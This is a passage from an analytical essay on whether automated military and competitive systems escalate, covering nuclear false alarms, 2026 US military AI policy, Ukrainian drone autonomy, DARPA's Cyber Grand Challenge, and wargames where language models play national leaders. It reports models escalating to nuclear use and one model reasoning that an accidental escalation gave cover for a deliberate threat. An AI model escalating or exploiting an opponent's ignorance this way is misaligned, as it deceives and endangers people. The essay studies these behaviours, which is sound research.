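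Sagan thought that American nuclear forces should have been a favourable case for high-reliability theory, but he found many near-accidents. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots headed for the runway in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. An officer drove out and flashed his headlights to stop them.

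The alarm, a safety device, nearly sent nuclear weapons into the air during a crisis. Sagan argued more generally that backups make a system more complicated and can cause new failures. He also found that people hid mistakes to avoid blame, which kept their organisations from learning. Defenders of high-reliability theory, including Todd La Porte, replied that the two theories were partly complementary and that Sagan had exaggerated their optimism.

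A record without a war is weak evidence for either side. Suppose that a well-designed system would turn one serious false alarm in a thousand into a war, and a badly designed one would do so one time in ten. The chance of getting through three alarms without a war is 99.7% in the first case and 72.9% in the second. Three peaceful outcomes therefore favour good design by a factor of only

$$\frac{0.997}{0.729} \approx 1.37$$

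It would take 29 such alarms, all ending peacefully, to favour good design by a factor of 20.

In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, procedures told officers to consult the independent sensors they had, so design deserves much of the credit for the safe outcome. In 1983 more depended on which officer was on duty, although his superiors would also have had to believe a warning before anyone launched missiles. All three alarms gave people at least several minutes to think, so even if the nuclear record reflects good design, it does not show that a system reacting in milliseconds would be safe.

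High reliability is also hard to achieve elsewhere in the armed forces. Hawley counts nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks among high-reliability organisations but excludes Patriot units, partly because the Army moves crews to other jobs before they become experts.

### American policy since January 2026

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the strategy that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI, alignment usually means a system does what its users intend, though Hegseth may also have meant agreement between offices.

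The strategy created a board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that, in a speech three days later, Hegseth included testing and evaluation among the areas where the department now treats barriers as "operational risks". Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy rather than a statute, so the board could in principle waive some of its testing rules. Nobody has publicly shown that the board has done so.

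*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) warns that fear of falling behind could lead armed forces to skip tests. Its main example is the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000, that condition contributed to a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so armed forces can skip tests even without pressure from an enemy.

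Scharre also found that armed forces tolerate accidents more than most employers would. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, almost a third of all deaths in the forces. But he acknowledged that armed forces also face strong institutional pressure to avoid accidents, since weapons must work in harsher conditions than most commercial products. He thought they might manage the risks of AI fairly well if they faced no competition.

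Speed and reliability do not always conflict. Hawley complained that the Pentagon left most testing until a system was nearly finished, when changing it was too expensive. Faster development could be safer if experienced crews tried early versions and engineers had time to fix the problems the crews found, but it would be more dangerous if it only shortened the final tests.

Some people within the American defence establishment want more caution. The introduction to the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), published at West Point, warns that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk". Annett, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, an essay for the National Defense University, observes that the emphasis on fast decisions tends to reduce attention to international norms. Unlike Hegseth's memorandum, neither publication sets policy.

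### Autonomy under fire in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how an enemy can push an armed force towards autonomy. Jamming often cuts the link between a small attack drone and its pilot shortly before impact. Both sides have responded with software that locks on to a target and steers the drone for the last part of its flight. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in March 2025 that this software could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

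A person still chooses the target for most of these drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in how Russian weapons appear, and outsiders can't easily check how often the drone does this. But it is clear enough that armed forces are automating more of what drones do, because enemy attacks on the communications link make human control harder to maintain.

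A designer facing such losses may reasonably accept more mistakes. A few-hundred-dollar attack drone flying over a front line with few civilians can do less accidental harm than a Patriot battery with thousands of friendly flights overhead. The same engineers might still be very careful with a long-range missile.

Ukraine has also built large numbers of interceptor drones to destroy Russian attack drones. In July 2025 President Zelensky called for at least 1,000 a day. Pilots steer many of them, and some can guide themselves in the final approach. This brings automated systems on opposing sides into direct contact, but interceptors mostly block attacks, so they add little to the loop gain. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war, so their experience is weak evidence of whether automated systems would start one.

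### Why finance moved the other way

Financial regulators responded to the crash of 2010 with price bands and stricter checks on orders. Knight Capital's failure in 2012 added to the pressure for better testing, and in 2014 the SEC required exchanges and clearing houses to test important systems and report serious failures. Competitors face the same controls, so a careful exchange doesn't lose business to a careless one by obeying them.

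The American armed forces also tightened control after their accidents in 2003. But the Air Force could restrict Patriot units because it had authority over them, and doing so carried little risk because Iraq's air force stayed on the ground and its missile attacks had almost ended. Against an enemy still firing missiles, the same restriction might have led to more deaths than it prevented, and commanders would have had a strong reason to lift it.

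## What experiments with automated opponents show

Automated systems have almost never faced each other in war, so the most direct evidence about how they interact comes from experiments. None of the main experiments directly compares hostile systems with merely competitive ones, but several show what makes automated opponents hold back and how easily they stop holding back.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

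On 4 August 2016, DARPA held a hacking tournament in Las Vegas in which automated systems competed without human help. More than 100 teams had entered, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and seven reached the final. Each team's system defended its own copies of the same deliberately flawed programs. It could patch them and attack the other teams' copies.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they designed the scoring. The final had 96 rounds. In each round, a system's score for each program was, in effect,

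$$100 \times \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the program ran slowly or stopped working properly. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation ranged from 1 to 2 and was higher when the system broke into more of the six rivals' copies of the program.

A system that did nothing earned 200 points for a program that nobody broke into. Breaking into one rival's copy raised its score to 233 and could cut the rival's from 200 to 100. The rival could lose about three times what the attacker gained, so the contest rewarded systems for hurting rivals as well as for raising their own scores.

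Installing a patch took the program offline for one round, for which it scored zero, and rivals could download the patched version to look for flaws. The organisers wanted to imitate the harm that downtime causes in real networks.

Suppose that a patch works perfectly and a system notices a break-in at once. Patching in advance costs 200 points. Waiting costs 100 points for the round of the break-in and 200 for the patch, but only if a break-in happens. If its probability is $p$, waiting is cheaper when

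$$300p < 200, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 programs in the final, so waiting for an attack before patching would have lost about 73 points per program on average. Price and colleagues also conclude that waiting would have scored better.

The teams chose very different patching policies. One generally replaced a program only after somebody had broken into it. Another replaced all but three of its programs, whether or not anyone had attacked them, and a third replaced about half. In interviews, some teams said the lost round had led them to delay patches and avoid patching a program twice. Most teams also avoided network filters, which could block attacks but might slow their programs down.

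The systems were much less restrained in attack, which carried no penalty. A system could attack each rival's copy of a program up to ten times a round, and a few launched generic attacks when they had nothing better. One of these guessed at secret data and was right once. After scoring, another team's attacks left the victim's computer running an endless loop, which could slow its other programs. One team planted a fake flaw that drew several rivals into useless attacks.

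fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, used the published score files to estimate how a system that did nothing would have done. It would have scored 258,500 points and come third, behind Mayhem with 270,042 and Xandra with 262,036. Mayhem won even though it did nothing in the last 30 or so rounds, because data was reaching it too slowly. The estimate may be a little too high, since some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked on an idle system. Still, defence did well in general. Xandra placed first in security and only fourth in evaluation, according to its developers, Davidson, Co and colleagues.

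The tournament supports part of the case for caution, because holding back can be a good strategy even against opponents who are trying to do harm. But the systems seem to have held back because patching carried a penalty, not because they faced adversaries. They acted freely when doing so carried no penalty. A general lesson from *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) is that scoring security with a single number can encourage bad security practices.

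The tournament also couldn't have produced much of a runaway, because the organisers capped the number of attacks and stopped systems from flooding each other with traffic. Armed forces have no common authority to impose such limits. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge doesn't show what would happen without them, because its systems didn't attack each other. *SoK* (2026) reports that in the final, in August 2025, seven autonomous systems spent about 143 hours looking for and patching flaws in 53 real software projects.

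### People in command of automated forces

Wargames can include the political decisions that a hacking contest leaves out. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) discusses a wargame at RAND, an American research organisation, in which people commanded highly automated forces. Players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, and the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation.

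Both results support the claim that enmity is destabilising. If commanders give systems more autonomy to look determined, a crisis weakens the defaults meant to control it. Machines also complicate deterrence, which once required people to understand only other people. Now a machine may have to interpret a human signal, or a person may have to guess whether a machine's move was deliberate.

One wargame proves very little, though. At the usual 95% confidence level, one escalation in one game is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. There was also no matching game with slower systems for comparison. Wong and colleagues recommended wargaming more scenarios and evaluating new systems for their potential to cause escalation.

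CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a better-designed set of games from early 2023, a randomised trial of how players in a crisis responded to uncertainty about a rival power's use of AI. Different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, and players generally combined several instruments of power, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. This is mildly reassuring about how people react to an automated rival, but because people made the decisions, the games did not test how two automated systems would react to each other.

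### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run many more games if language models, the programs behind chatbots, play the leaders. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had copies of the same model lead eight invented countries, which interacted for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models in games that began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

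All five models escalated to some extent. The most escalatory was the only one not trained with human feedback, according to a summary of the study by Stanford HAI, a research institute. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. The scoring gave those outliers great weight, since a nuclear attack added 60 points and an offer of peace talks subtracted only 2.

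Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version with a small model that had little safety training, running each condition ten times. The average escalation score was 6.37 with the original instructions and fell 57%, to 2.76, when they asked the model to write down some thoughts about de-escalation before acting. That prompt also eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred roughly six times across the ten runs with the original instructions. Making the model's choices less random cut the score by up to 48%.

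Adding fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words made this difference, which is good evidence that a conservative default can work if somebody chooses to include it. But every country got the same cautious instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only one side is cautious. Escalation still grew over the 14 days, though more slowly.

### Payne's nuclear crises

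*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on one-sided caution. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more escalatory one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

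At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but two of these were accidents in which the simulation raised a lesser nuclear choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing.

The pairings suggest that one side's restraint may not be enough to prevent escalation. Payne gave each action a hidden score, with nuclear signalling at 125 and tactical nuclear use starting at 450. In a scenario about defending an alliance, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went above 125. Against Claude in the same scenario, GPT-5.2 stayed at or below 250, but Claude reached 575 and GPT-5.2 lost. When Claude played Gemini, the game reached 850 in 16 turns. These are single games, so chance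 may explain some of the differences, but they fit the idea that stability depends on the combination of both sides' reactions.

Deadlines seem to have mattered too. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, and it went from losing every game to winning six of eight. But the deadline games also had different scenarios, such as a struggle for a regime's survival or fear of a first strike, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The result resembles the behaviour of crews who follow cautious rules until they think an attack is minutes away, though the causes may be quite different.

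Secrecy about accidents made things worse in some games. Claude wrote that its opponent didn't know an escalation had been accidental, and that this could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A side in a friendlier game would have had more reason to explain the mistake. An explanation might not have helped much, because the models' actions matched their announced intentions only about 70% of the time on average.

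The biggest weakness for our purposes is that every game had a winner, even those that ended in all-out nuclear war. Payne's scoring made the games closer to zero-sum than most wars are, and may have encouraged escalation. The scoring can't fully explain the escalation, since GPT-5.2 played a long, calm game against itself under the same rules. The study hadn't been peer-reviewed when it appeared, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

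### Evidence of restraint, and its limits

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use. The researchers put 151 scenarios about nuclear policy to eight models, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

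The contrast with Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because he counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn, or about 31 decisions in all. The model most willing to use nuclear weapons in the benchmark did so in 1.9% of answers. If each decision in a game carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one nuclear attack would be

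$$1 - 0.981^{31} \approx 45\%$$

So a model that almost always shows restraint could still use nuclear weapons in nearly half of its games. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in models and rules, and from the two sides reacting to each other, which a benchmark of separate questions can't measure.

The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. The rate of nuclear threats and use rose by at most 8 percentage points when they added sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and suggested a nuclear strike. The choice of country mattered more. The rate averaged 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of the variation between countries may reflect real differences in policy, since the models often cited China's promise not to use nuclear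 weapons first.

The language a model reasons in can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision at the end of a fictional crisis. Their side had nuclear weapons, the other did not, and a launch guaranteed victory. When already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. Telling it to reason only in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, gave 37%. Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

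Restraint also depended on who was ahead. In the English runs, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when the sides were level or it was winning, but it launched in 90% of runs when it was losing. The test was extreme because retaliation was impossible and the model was told that its leaders expected it to win. Still, the result is another reason to doubt that caution in quiet conditions predicts caution under pressure.

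These studies are better evidence about language models as advisers than about weapons that react in milliseconds. They mainly show that the same system can look cautious or reckless depending on its instructions, its opponent and the rules of the game, so adversarial intent alone does not determine how it behaves.

### The missing experiment

No published war simulation seems to vary hostility, caution or a central halt while keeping everything else the same. Economists have simulated markets with and without trading halts, but a market model on its own can't show how hostility affects stability.

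A better experiment would put the same agents into four settings. Each has a rough counterpart in the world.

| Payoffs | Authority that can pause both sides | No common authority |
|---|---|---|
| Market-like | A share exchange with trading halts | Crypto exchanges in October 2025 |
| War-like | The Cyber Grand Challenge | Two opposing armed forces |

Each agent would be rewarded only for its own result under market-like payoffs, while under war-like payoffs it would also gain half of whatever the other agent lost. A runaway would still be a net loss for both agents in every setting.

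The agents can't just follow fixed rules. If a program is set to answer every attack with 0.8 attacks, changing the payoffs would change its score but not its behavior. Payoffs affect a system through the people who design it or through its own learning. The experiment therefore needs two stages. Identical learning programs would first adapt to one of the four settings. Researchers would then stop the programs from learning, introduce small false alarms and watch what happened. A parallel version could ask human engineers to design the agents, since the argument for military caution is largely about what engineers do when they expect an enemy.

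Researchers should measure how often runaways start separately from how far they go. They could count a runaway as started when activity reaches ten times the original disturbance, and have the authority pause both sides at fifty times. The pause would limit the size of a runaway almost by definition, but it might also affect how often runaways start, because agents that expect a pause might become careless or rush to act before it. Testing agents trained with a pause in a setting without one would show how much they had come to rely on it.

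A third variable should be how much an agent loses by waiting to confirm an attack. In some runs it would lose little, and in others it would lose most of its forces if the attack was real. The record of Patriot crews suggests that this variable could matter at least as much as hostility.

An experiment with two payoffs, two types of authority and two penalties for delay would have eight conditions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% and a 10% rate of runaways, researchers would need about 430 independently trained pairs of agents in each condition, or roughly 3,400 in all. Running that many trials would be impossible with human wargames but feasible with simple software agents.

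If the agents trained with war-like payoffs started fewer runaways, that would support the case for military caution. If they started more, or took them further, that would support the opposing case. If removing the authority did equal damage under both sets of payoffs, the lack of an authority would matter more than hostility.

Payne's game would be easier to start with because its code is public. Researchers could run each of his scenarios with and without a deadline, and add a rule that both sides lose in an all-out nuclear war. They could also instruct neither side, one side or both to be cautious. Even a few hundred games would show whether a cautious player makes a reckless one less aggressive or just loses to it.
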